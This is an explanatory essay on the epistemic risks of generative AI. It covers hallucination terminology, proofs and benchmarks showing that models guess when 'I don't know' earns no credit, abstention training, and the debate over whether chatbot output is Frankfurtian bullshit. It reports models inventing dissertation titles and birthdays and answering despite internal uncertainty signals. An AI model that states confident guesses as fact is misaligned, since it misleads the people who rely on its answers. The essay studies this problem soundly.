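# Epistemic risks of generative AI: hallucination, bullshit and training on machine-written text

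## How language models produce statements, and what can go wrong

Large language models are computer programs that write text a small piece at a time, following patterns in the enormous body of text used to train them. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them, and people use these systems to look things up, summarise documents and ask for advice. By early 2026, at least 700 million people were using the leading AI systems every week, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with contributions from more than 100 experts.

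"Epistemic" means relating to knowledge, and an epistemic risk is a risk to what people believe, what they know and what they can check. A reader who accepts an invented date has a false belief. If the date is correct but its source would have supplied a wrong one just as smoothly, the reader has a true belief but hardly knows the date. And if a correct date comes with no hint of its origin, the reader has to repeat the research to check it.

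Checking statements matters because nobody can check many of them alone. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, starts from an older point in philosophy that no one has the time or means to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, such as scientists and journalists. Language models are now part of this chain of testimony. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), guidance from the US standards agency, describes the high-integrity information that the chain should carry as information that distinguishes fact from opinion and inference, states its uncertainties, and can be traced to its original sources.

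### Pretraining

In May 2025, Adam Kalai of OpenAI, Nachum and colleagues asked three popular models for the title of Kalai's dissertation (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). The question is a useful example for following how a model is made, because it has a single right answer that few people have written down.

Developers first collect text from the internet and other sources, clean it, and cut it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model is a large network of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. Given a stretch of text, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next. The training software compares those probabilities with the token that did come next, then adjusts the weights so that the network would have given that token a slightly higher probability. Pretraining, the first stage of training, repeats this process for weeks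 or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Training a language model lowers its average penalty on the training text. The penalty for a piece of text x is −log p(x), where p(x) is the probability the model gives to x. The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of one half and 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The formula does not measure truth, so a false sentence in the corpus affects the weights in the same way as a true one. Training encourages accuracy indirectly, because where most of the text on a subject is correct, the most likely continuation usually is too.

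This stage produces a base model. Its parameters hold a great deal of information about the world, which Marchal and colleagues call parametric knowledge. The information is held as tendencies to continue text in one way or another, and the model has no stored documents to consult. A base model also isn't yet good at conversation. Given the dissertation question, it might well continue with a second quiz question, since questions in the corpus often come in lists.

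A language model has learned plenty about how computer science titles sound, and probably a fair amount about Kalai's field, but it may not have learned the title of his dissertation. Large models seldom make mistakes about Einstein's dissertation, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because so many texts refer to it. When a fact appears once or never in the corpus, the model has too little statistical evidence to tell the right title from others of the same kind.

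### Post-training

Developers then train the base model to respond to requests. In supervised fine-tuning, they train it on chosen examples, such as questions with good replies. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, and a reward signal strengthens the tendencies behind some of them and weakens those behind others. Where software can check the result, as in mathematics or programming, the reward can depend on whether the answer is correct. For most other requests, developers have relied on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or compare answers and training adjusts the model's weights to favour the sort they preferred. Developers also increasingly use synthetic data at this stage, meaning training material generated by a model or other software, because it saves labour.

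After post-training, a model answers the dissertation question, and how it answers depends on which replies were rewarded. A rater who has never heard of Kalai cannot tell his real title from a plausible fake, and may well mark down "I don't know" as unhelpful. Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that RLHF and similar methods reduce some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, but an attentive rater has a decent chance of spotting those errors and is less likely to catch a false title for an obscure work.

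In 2025, three language models gave wrong answers about the dissertation, which dates from 2001. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, gave the title "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" and the year 2002. DeepSeek's model gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", Harvard, 2005, and Meta's Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", MIT, 2007. The errors are hard to notice because all three titles are plausible.

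Models have improved a lot since then, but the balance between answering and abstaining (declining to answer, or replying "I don't know") still changes between releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that the model abstained less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on factual questions without access to documents. It gave more correct answers but also more incorrect ones, and its net score was slightly lower, though the difference was within the error bars. Which model is better depends on how much a wrong answer would harm the person asking.

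### Retrieval

None of the three models searched the web for Kalai's title, but many chatbots now combine a model with a search tool or a connection to a database. Roughly speaking, retrieval software turns the question into a search, takes text from the pages it finds, and gives that text to the model together with the question. The model then generates its answer as a continuation of both.

Retrieval changes the text that the next-token probabilities depend on and leaves the weights as they were. With a university catalogue entry in the prompt, the real title becomes by far the most likely continuation, even if the parameters hold only a faint trace of it. Retrieval also lets developers keep a system current without repeating pretraining, and lets the system attach a link, which may be more useful than the answer to someone who wants to check it.

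A model that uses search can still make errors. The search may miss the right page, or the page may contain a mistake. The model can also write a sentence that doesn't match the page it found, because it still generates text in the same way. Kalai and colleagues say their account of errors also covers models with search.

### Hallucination, or confabulation

Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods that a language model produces, and the three dissertation titles fit this definition. The word "plausible" excludes gibberish and spelling mistakes, which don't mislead anyone for long.

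Researchers commonly divide hallucinations by what they contradict. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the prompt, including any document in it. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 returned 2 or 3 in ten separate trials, although the word was in the prompt. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives another example, in which an article reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, but a model's summary says they rejected it. Extrinsic hallucinations contradict the training data or the outside world, and the prompt may contain nothing that reveals the error. The same paper gives the example of a claim that the "Parisian Tiger", an animal that never existed, was hunted to extinction in 1885.

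The distinction between hallucination and factual error is less clear when a system uses retrieval, and usage has not settled. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) follows researchers who separate hallucination from factuality. They define hallucination as a mismatch between the answer and the evidence the model should have used, and factuality as agreement with the world, which must be judged against an outside authority. Suppose a search returns a page that dates Kalai's dissertation to 2002, when the correct year is 2001. Under the evidence-based definition, a system that repeats the wrong date has not hallucinated, but one that correctly answers "2001" has. Two benchmarks could score these answers in opposite ways, so a hallucination rate means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

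Some authors want to drop the word "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a sensory experience with no outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, propose "confabulation" instead, the clinical term for a false memory produced with no intention to deceive, as happens in some forms of dementia. They admit that fewer people understand it. Vannacci (2026) agrees with them in *Borrowing Carefully*, arguing that "hallucination" wrongly implies an error of perception. NIST uses "confabulation" as its official term, both for confidently presented false content and for output that diverges from the prompt or contradicts the system's earlier output.

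The term "confabulation" has problems too, because a patient who confabulates has a memory and typically believes the story. de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, favour the term but concede that the likeness is in outward behaviour and that the underlying mechanisms are quite different. *Large language models as cognitive shortcuts* rejects both "hallucination" and "confabulation" because each assumes a mind that perceives, believes or intends.

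A narrower use of "confabulation" avoids some of this because it can be tested. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses the word only for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random numbers used in generating text. A model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right variant of a protein on one run and a wrong variant on the next, even with identical instructions. Repeating the question exposes this kind of error, but not a misconception that the model learned from its training text and reproduces every time. De Boer and colleagues would not count such a misconception as confabulation, because the model is "simply misinformed".

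### Four failures that are easy to confuse

*LLMs, Truth, and Democracy* (Coeckelbergh, 2025), a philosopher's overview of the risks, treats hallucination as one of several distinct problems concerning AI and truth. The distinction is useful because correcting false sentences deals with only one of them.

The most obvious failure is a false statement, such as one of the invented dissertation titles, which someone with access to a library catalogue can refute in a minute. A false statement may be accidental, or a person may have asked for it, as when a political campaign uses a model to write misinformation.

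A statement made without regard for truth differs from a false statement because it may be true. If a model is asked for the birthday of someone who barely appears in its training text and guesses a date at random, it will be right about once in 365 tries. It produces the correct answer in the same way as the wrong ones. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called speech produced without regard for its truth "bullshit", and philosophers disagree about whether the term applies to machines.

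*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) raises a concern about the effect on readers. It uses the term "Epistemia", from earlier work, for the condition in which plausible wording replaces the weighing of evidence, and argues that generative systems have no internal mechanism for testing or withdrawing a claim. That argument seems too strong, since Kalai and colleagues cite findings that a model's internal activity carries signals about whether its answer is accurate. Marchal and colleagues also question how much the inner workings matter. They favour the view that a system can give justified answers without understanding truth, so long as it tracks the truth reliably. Reliability is the first thing a reader would want to know about, but high average accuracy does not show which sentence is wrong, and a smooth style removes a clue that might have helped.

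A chatbot can mislead without saying anything false by presenting only one side. Suppose a resident asks about a planned bypass and gets five accurate sentences about shorter journeys and quieter streets, but nothing about the cost or the farmland. A fact-checker would find no errors, yet the resident would get a lopsided picture and have no reason to suspect it. Coeckelbergh connects this kind of filtering with epistemic bubbles, in which other views don't reach people, and with echo chambers, in which people learn to distrust outside sources. Both weaken what philosophers call epistemic agency, a person's control over how their beliefs form and change, because it is hard to revise a belief in response to an objection one has never met.

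The remaining failure occurs when a model or the public learns from machine-written text. For example, one of the invented titles could end up in an automatically written biography of Kalai. A crawler could then collect the page, adding the title to the next model's training text, while another chatbot could find the biography through search and cite it. A careful reader who compared the two systems would find that they agreed and that there was a source, even though both answers and the source repeated the same invented title.

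Such loops have plenty of machine-written text to draw on. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote about 9% of newly published US news articles in whole or in part. Developers also train models on machine-written text on purpose. Anthropic, for example, lists synthetic data from other models among the training data for Claude Mythos 5.1. This can be sensible, but NIST warns that over-reliance on synthetic data can lead to "model collapse", where the new model's output loses some of the variety in the original data. Coeckelbergh's concern is that even if all the text in the loop is true, it might grow stale because no new opinions or arguments come in from outside.

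## Why models invent facts: a proof and a benchmark

In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. Kalai and colleagues explain separately why the model couldn't tell the right date from a wrong one and why it gave a date instead of saying "I don't know". They trace the first problem to the statistics of pretraining and the second mostly to the tests that developers use to compare models. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) revises both arguments for the journal *Nature* and adds experiments.

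### Generating text and judging it

The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, which rules out the obvious cause of a model's errors. It concerns models that do reasonably well at the task of pretraining, which is to match the probabilities of real text, including text the model hasn't seen. This restriction is needed because some models never make errors. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes none, and neither does one that only recites its error-free training documents, but both are bad at the pretraining task.

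It works by comparing text generation with a simpler task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid. Imagine a pile of plausible statements. Half come from real, error-free text and half are errors picked at random, and a classifier has to say which are which. Any language model can do this job, because it assigns a probability to every statement. If there are |E| possible errors, the rule is to accept a statement when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E| and to reject it otherwise. The theorem then says:

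error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that the model generates an error, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of real text that does.

The factor of two arises in both kinds of error the classifier can make. It may accept a false statement because the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. Each false statement makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the pile, so the model generates it more than twice as often as it appears there. The classifier may also reject true statements. Suppose it rejects 30% of real text, which is 15% of the pile. A calibrated model also puts about 30% of its own output below the threshold. There are only |V| true statements, and each one below the threshold has a probability of at most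 1/|E|, so little of that output can be true and the rest must be errors.

The bound is nearly exact for a birthday that appears nowhere in the training text. One date is right and the other 364 are wrong. A model with no information gives each date a probability of 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date and gets half the pile wrong. Doubling one half and subtracting 1/364 gives a minimum error rate of 99.73% for the model. Its actual error rate is 364/365, which also rounds to 99.73%.

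If the model instead replied "I don't know" every time, it would make no errors, which the theorem allows. All of its output would be a reply that doesn't appear in real text about this person, so δ would rise to 1 and cancel the rest of the bound. A model can avoid these errors only by being badly calibrated.

Pretraining discourages such miscalibration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days to which she gives a 70% chance. The theorem requires only a weaker condition, a match at a single threshold. If too much of the model's output lay above the threshold, scaling those probabilities down slightly would lower its average penalty on the training text, and training tends to make improvements of this kind. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the penalty under such a rescaling, so it should be close to zero once training has made the easy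 improvements. OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 fit this account. The model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Facts that appear only once

Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but a model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, Kalai and colleagues derive a more concrete bound from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once.

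The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 1,000 birthday notices and finds that 200 are about people who appear only once. New names are still turning up often, and by Turing's estimate the next notice has about a 20% chance of being about someone new. A model trained on these notices has no information about that person, so any date it gives will almost certainly be wrong. So if 20% of birthday facts appear only once in the training text, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

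The model in the proof can have a perfect memory. The proof uses singletons only to estimate how much the model has never seen, so it doesn't imply that models forget whatever they have seen only once. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated algorithm that memorises every answer in its training data. For unseen questions, it abstains at the rate found in real text and otherwise picks an answer at random. Its error rate is almost exactly the singleton rate, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

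The "at least 20%" figure leaves out correction terms. With N training examples, the theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, plus 2/364 for birthdays, plus δ, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated model. For such a model, the guaranteed error rate drops from 20% to under 8% with a million examples and to about 18% with 100 million. The theorem also assumes that each fact has one right answer and one wording, and that people ask about each fact as often as the training text mentions it. Kalai and colleagues expect messier real conditions to produce more errors. They cite experiments by Miao and Kearns that largely support the predicted relationship.

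A low singleton rate doesn't guarantee accuracy. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, which fits the theory, but they have often invented academic references, even though most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that these models may represent the facts poorly. Their clearest example of a poor model is an old kind that predicted each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", it uses only the words "out of", so it can't determine whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Its error rate on the pair is at least one half, however much text it trains on. In a milder case, DeepSeek-V3 miscounted the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted correctly.

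### The dispute over inevitability

Several papers argue that no language model can be free of hallucination. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) collects the main arguments. One uses Cantor's diagonal method. If we list every possible model and every possible question, we can define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's, and so on, so that every model gets at least one question wrong.

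Mohsin and colleagues also claim that every model fails infinitely often, but their proof has a slip. It picks the model to contradict at step k by taking the remainder of k divided by k + 1, which is always k, so it still establishes only one failure per model. A schedule that returns to every model infinitely often would repair the proof.

The diagonal argument relies on a "truth" built to contradict the models, so it is hard to apply to questions people ask. Another argument uses the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model must give infinitely many wrong answers to such questions, because if it gave only finitely many, someone could correct them with a lookup table and build the program that Turing proved impossible. This argument is closer to real use, since programmers ask chatbots whether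 a loop will terminate. A further argument is that a model of finite size can't store an unlimited number of unrelated facts.

The disagreement with Kalai and colleagues is about how to count "I don't know". In the diagonal argument, an abstention counts as a hallucination because it differs from the designated answer. In the halting argument, the only possible answers are yes and no. Kalai and colleagues treat abstention as valid, and their counterexample to inevitability is a system that never hallucinates because it has a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to anything else. Their theorem applies to base models because those are calibrated, but a model may no longer be calibrated after post-training. In a summary for OpenAI, they accept that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some real questions are unanswerable, but deny that a model has to answer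 those questions falsely.

If a hallucination is a plausible falsehood, Kalai and colleagues are right that models can avoid hallucinating. No model can answer every question correctly, but it can decline the ones it would get wrong. Their counterexample would be a very poor chatbot, though. They also cite work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who found that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training text must either produce some invalid output or lose part of the range of valid output. That seems a more serious worry than the halting problem, because a language model's usefulness depends largely on its range.

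### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else. On such a test, a random guess at someone's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, and "I don't know" scores zero. Some guess always has a better expected score than abstaining, however unsure the model is. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. The exception, WildBench, grades answers on a ten-point scale. "I don't know" might score 3 or 4 because it is unhelpful, while a fair answer containing factual errors could score 5 or 6.

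This kind of grading can hide large differences in how often models give wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues found that on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on most of the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini is the better model. If a correct answer adds a point and a wrong answer subtracts one, o4-mini scores −56 out of 100 and GPT-5-mini about −5. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy came from abstaining. When both models were instructed to make their best guess, it answered 21.8% correctly and o4-mini 20.2%.

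As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose penalising errors and stating the penalty in the question. For a confidence threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. If a model has probability q of being right, its expected score from answering is q − (1−q) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when q is greater than t.

| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score if 70% sure | Expected score if 80% sure |
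|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −2.00 | −1.00 |

The 2025 preprint misprints the penalty at t = 0.75 as 2, but the *Nature* version implies the correct value, 3. With a penalty of 2, a model that is 70% sure has an expected gain of 0.1 points from answering, although the instructions are to answer only when more than 75% sure.

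Some school examinations have used error penalties for years. The newer part of the proposal is to tell the model about the penalties and to build them into mainstream benchmarks, since developers can ignore a separate hallucination test. To test whether this would change developers' incentives, Kalai and colleagues added a safeguard to four models (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5): each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged that its answers disagreed. The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but also reduced accuracy, from 49% to 36% for Grok 4, so a developer trying to maximize accuracy would leave it out. When the question stated a penalty of 1 per error, the safeguard raised every model's score.

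The safeguard also raised scores slightly when the stated penalty was zero, but that is weaker evidence because it then chose the better of two answers and never abstained. Stating the penalty for an error did not make the models abstain often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, which is worse than if they had never answered.

The arithmetic behind the case against right-or-wrong grading is strong, but it is less clear how much of the hallucination in today's models comes from such grading. Kalai and colleagues argue, plausibly, that developers choose data, designs and training methods with benchmark scores in mind. However, their experiment measures what a scoring rule would favour, not what developers did. Raters who prefer confident answers could also push a model towards guessing. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the practical difficulty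 that people using a chatbot rarely say how sure they want it to be.

### Training models to abstain

Developers can also put the same incentive into training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Granite (2 billion parameters) and Qwen (4 billion), on four-option questions from medical entrance exams. A correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" earned a reward that varied from run to run.

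| Reward for "I don't know" | Granite: correct / wrong / abstained (%) | Qwen: correct / wrong / abstained (%) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With a reward of r for abstaining, a model scores higher by answering only when its chance of being right exceeds (1 + r)/2. At r = −0.5 that threshold is 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess among four options, so it makes sense that neither model abstained. At r = 0.3 it is 65%. Granite was originally right less than half the time, so it would score higher by always abstaining unless it could pick out the questions it knew. Qwen was better at picking out what it knew. It made about a third as many errors as the original model, which got 32.5% wrong, but its correct answers fell from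 67.5% to 48%.

Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never said "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and at −0.25 the trained model still never abstained. Training it on examples that included "I don't know" before reinforcement learning got it to abstain on 39% of problems. Compared with the original model given the option to abstain, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26% and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

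Some of the difficulty may lie in how a model's internal parts combine. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked inside ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters just before each produced the first token of its reply. They compared the scores of two tokens, the highest-scoring one that would begin an answer and the highest-scoring one that would begin an abstention. The higher of the two matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the difference between the scores favoured answering more strongly for the answerable one about 81% of the time on average. Yet the models leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions.

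Nguyen and colleagues then looked for the parts of the network responsible by training an adjustable gate on each part and checking which gates resisted pressure to open or close. A median of 5% of the parts mattered. Parts that favoured answering tended to act in earlier layers, while parts that favoured abstaining came later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the answer-promoting parts tenfold nearly eliminated needless abstentions, but the model still answered some unanswerable questions even when the abstention-promoting parts were made a thousand times stronger.

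This supports the view that a model can carry a warning signal and answer anyway. But before any intervention, the same models wrongly abstained on 32% of answerable questions, about as often as they wrongly answered unanswerable ones, so making them more cautious in general wouldn't be enough. A small classifier that read the relevant parts directly cut wrongful abstentions to 13% and raised the share of correct decisions by about 12 percentage points. The study covers questions that have no available answer, such as ones about an unknown future, but not facts a model has forgotten, such as a birthday. The largest commercial models may also work differently.

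### What AA-Omniscience measures

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has built a test of the kind Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated system wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out the ambiguous and easy ones. Models answer without search or other tools. They are told that they should answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong.

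Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Three measures come out of these grades:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The net score, originally the Omniscience Index, is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. It runs from −100 to 100.
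- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including partial answers and abstentions.

The net score subtracts one point per error, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the scheme above. A model that never answers scores zero, which would have put it fourth in November 2025, because only three of the 36 models tested scored above zero. The best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8 with an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 at its high setting was more accurate, at 39%, but its hallucination rate was 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions incorrectly. Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of only 16% but a hallucination rate of 26%, which works out to a higher net score than GPT-5's.

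Current models do much better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first at its Max setting, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. It answers about 12% of the questions wrongly, out of the 21% it doesn't get right, so its hallucination rate is roughly 57%. Two settings of Google's Gemini 4, Argon (High) and Carbon (Medium), have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%.

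These figures are compatible because the hallucination rate excludes the questions a model answers correctly. Suppose a model gives 40 correct answers in 100, gives 30 wrong ones and abstains on 30. Its hallucination rate is 50%, lower than Fable's, yet it makes more than twice as many false statements. A model that answers relatively few questions correctly can also have a low rate. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards, has the third lowest, at 8%. Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy can't be much above 65%, because the top three net scores all belong to versions of Fable and the third is 64. Argon answers fewer questions correctly than Fable does, but it gets fewer than 4% of all questions wrong.

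Fable scores higher than Argon when each error loses one point. If each error lost nine points, the same answers would give Fable a score of about −29, lower than if it had answered no questions. Fable might well abstain more, though, if the instructions stated that penalty.

The best net score rose from 4.8 to 67 in about a year, but the two scores aren't directly comparable because the questions changed. For version 1.1, launched in October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Easier questions are therefore unlikely to explain the rise. Memorising the published questions doesn't seem to explain it either, since net scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average across 86 models.

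How often a model abstains also depends on the kind of question. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* reports a test in which 57 models had to classify microbes with invented species names and could reply "NA" for an unknown species. Individual models classified between 0.5% and 92% of the invented species anyway, and GPT-5-nano, one of OpenAI's smaller models, did best. The full GPT-5 correctly rejected 97.5% of the names, although on AA-Omniscience it had given a wrong answer instead of abstaining on most of the questions it didn't get right. The different instructions may explain part of the gap. Models may also detect an unfamiliar name more easily than a missing detail about something familiar.

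## Whether machine text is bullshit in Frankfurt's sense

A model that guesses a birthday may be right, but only by luck. Some philosophers conclude that everything such a model writes is bullshit, in the technical sense Harry Frankfurt gave the word in an essay. Others reply that only a speaker with a mind can bullshit, or that the charge overlooks how developers now train models. The dispute is partly about what the word means. But if the fault lies in how a model produces its statements, even a model that is nearly always right could have that fault.

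### Frankfurt's liar and bullshitter

A liar has to consider what is true. To lie about how much money is in his pocket, he must think he knows the amount, and he needs a false figure that fits what his listener already knows. Frankfurt (1988), in *On bullshit*, first published in 1986, contrasts the liar with a speaker who doesn't care whether what he says is true. Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people are what make it wonderful. The politician has no idea whether that is true and doesn't mind whether anyone believes it, as long as the remark sounds sincere.

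The politician's remark may well be true, since a bullshitter fakes things without necessarily getting them wrong. Frankfurt compares bullshit to a counterfeit, such as a forged banknote, which can match the real thing in every detail and be wrong only in its origin.

Frankfurt's bullshitter deceives his audience about what he is doing. He appears to be trying to tell the truth, but he is trying neither to report it nor to conceal it. Unlike a liar, he need not misrepresent the facts or his own beliefs about them.

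One of Frankfurt's examples doesn't quite fit this description. Fania Pascal, recovering from having her tonsils out, told Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. He was disgusted and replied that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt suspects that Wittgenstein may have been joking, but takes the story at face value. Pascal wasn't lying, because she did feel awful. Wittgenstein objected to her making up a description without considering whether it was accurate. Frankfurt calls this indifference to how things are the essence of bullshit. But he later says that bullshitters necessarily try to deceive others about what they are doing, and Pascal was hardly trying to do that. The discrepancy is a minor problem when the concept is applied to people, but it matters a great deal for machines, which might meet the condition about indifference but not the one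 about deception.

Frankfurt considers bullshit a greater enemy of truth than lying because a liar still responds to the facts, while someone who bullshits habitually may stop paying attention to them. He also thinks bullshit is unavoidable whenever circumstances require people to talk about things they don't know. A benchmark that gives no credit for "I don't know" similarly rewards a model for guessing.

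### Cohen's alternative

G. A. Cohen's *Deeper into Bullshit* argues that Frankfurt described only one kind of bullshit, which he identified by the speaker's state of mind. Cohen was interested in academic writing and wanted to identify bullshit by looking at the text. A student who repeats nonsense because she sincerely believes it is profound isn't indifferent to the truth, but in Cohen's view what she repeats is still bullshit.

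The textual fault that interests Cohen most is "unclarifiable unclarity". A text has this fault if it is obscure and can't be made clear without becoming something else. Cohen borrows a test from a colleague, Arthur Brown, which is to add or remove the word "not". If the sentence sounds just as plausible afterwards, the reader hasn't grasped any definite claim. Cohen also counts as bullshit arguments that are grossly deficient in logic or evidence, and speculation that nobody could check, such as the remark that people think about sex more than they did a hundred years ago. He requires that the text also fail to suggest anything worthwhile, which excludes good poetry.

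According to Prospect magazine, Frankfurt replied that Cohen refuses to say what "clear" means. He added that a text may look absurd because it is original and complex, and that scholars may make sense of it later.

Cohen's account looks better suited to machines because it requires no view about whether a model has a mind, but it leaves out most of what people complain about in chatbots. It would cover a chatbot's vague paragraph about leadership, for example, but not an invented date or dissertation title. "Adam Kalai was born on 3 July" is a clear sentence. Adding "not" makes it much more plausible, so it passes Brown's test, and anyone with the right record can check it.

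Frankfurt's account fits the invented date well but is harder to apply to the machine. Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT*, propose that chatbots play a "language game of bullshit" and study it with statistical text analysis. Such analysis can identify a characteristic style. But if Frankfurt is right that a counterfeit can be an exact copy, it can't settle whether a particular sentence is bullshit, because a sincere speaker might have written the same words.

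### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

In 2024, Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater of the University of Glasgow applied Frankfurt's idea to chatbots in *ChatGPT is bullshit*. Others had already made the comparison, but Wyatt (2026), in *Output first*, credits this paper with starting the recent debate.

Hicks and colleagues first reject two other terms for false machine text, "lies" and "hallucinations". They adopt a definition on which a liar says something he believes is false and intends his listener to believe it. Lying therefore requires some concern with what is true, and they see none in a system that continues text plausibly. They reject "hallucination" because a model can't misperceive if it doesn't perceive anything. The word also suggests a malfunction, but a model writes false sentences by the same process as true ones.

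"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) also objects to the term "hallucination" on practical grounds. If a model's errors came from misperceiving its sources, connecting it to real ones should fix them, and the paper argues that such attempts had largely failed. This objection is weaker now because retrieval can supply facts that a model lacks, though it is fallible.

Their main argument runs as follows:

1. Bullshit is any utterance whose speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
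2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey the truth, so it is indifferent to the truth.
4. If it has intentions, they match its design. Its designers built it to write convincing, humanlike text, so it is again indifferent to the truth.
5. Therefore, whatever ChatGPT writes is bullshit.

The charge of bullshit covers ChatGPT's true statements as well as its false ones. Hicks and colleagues accept that ChatGPT will be right more often than chance, because people are, and so true sentences are more likely continuations than false ones. Human bullshitters also get plenty right, since some truth makes their talk more convincing. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, an article by the same three philosophers in Scientific American, repeats that ChatGPT is bullshitting even when it makes true statements.

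So far the argument establishes only "soft bullshit", which involves no intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda, as in Pascal's remark about the dog. "Hard bullshit" includes that intention, which Frankfurt's stricter definition requires.

Such an intention is easiest to find in the user. A student who hands in an essay by ChatGPT may not care whether it is true, but wants the marker to think an attentive person wrote it. ChatGPT contributes far more to this than a pen or a thesaurus would, so Hicks and colleagues call it a bullshit machine. In Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, the linguist Mark Liberman suggests the phrase "Frankfurtian bullshit by proxy", which suits the student's essay.

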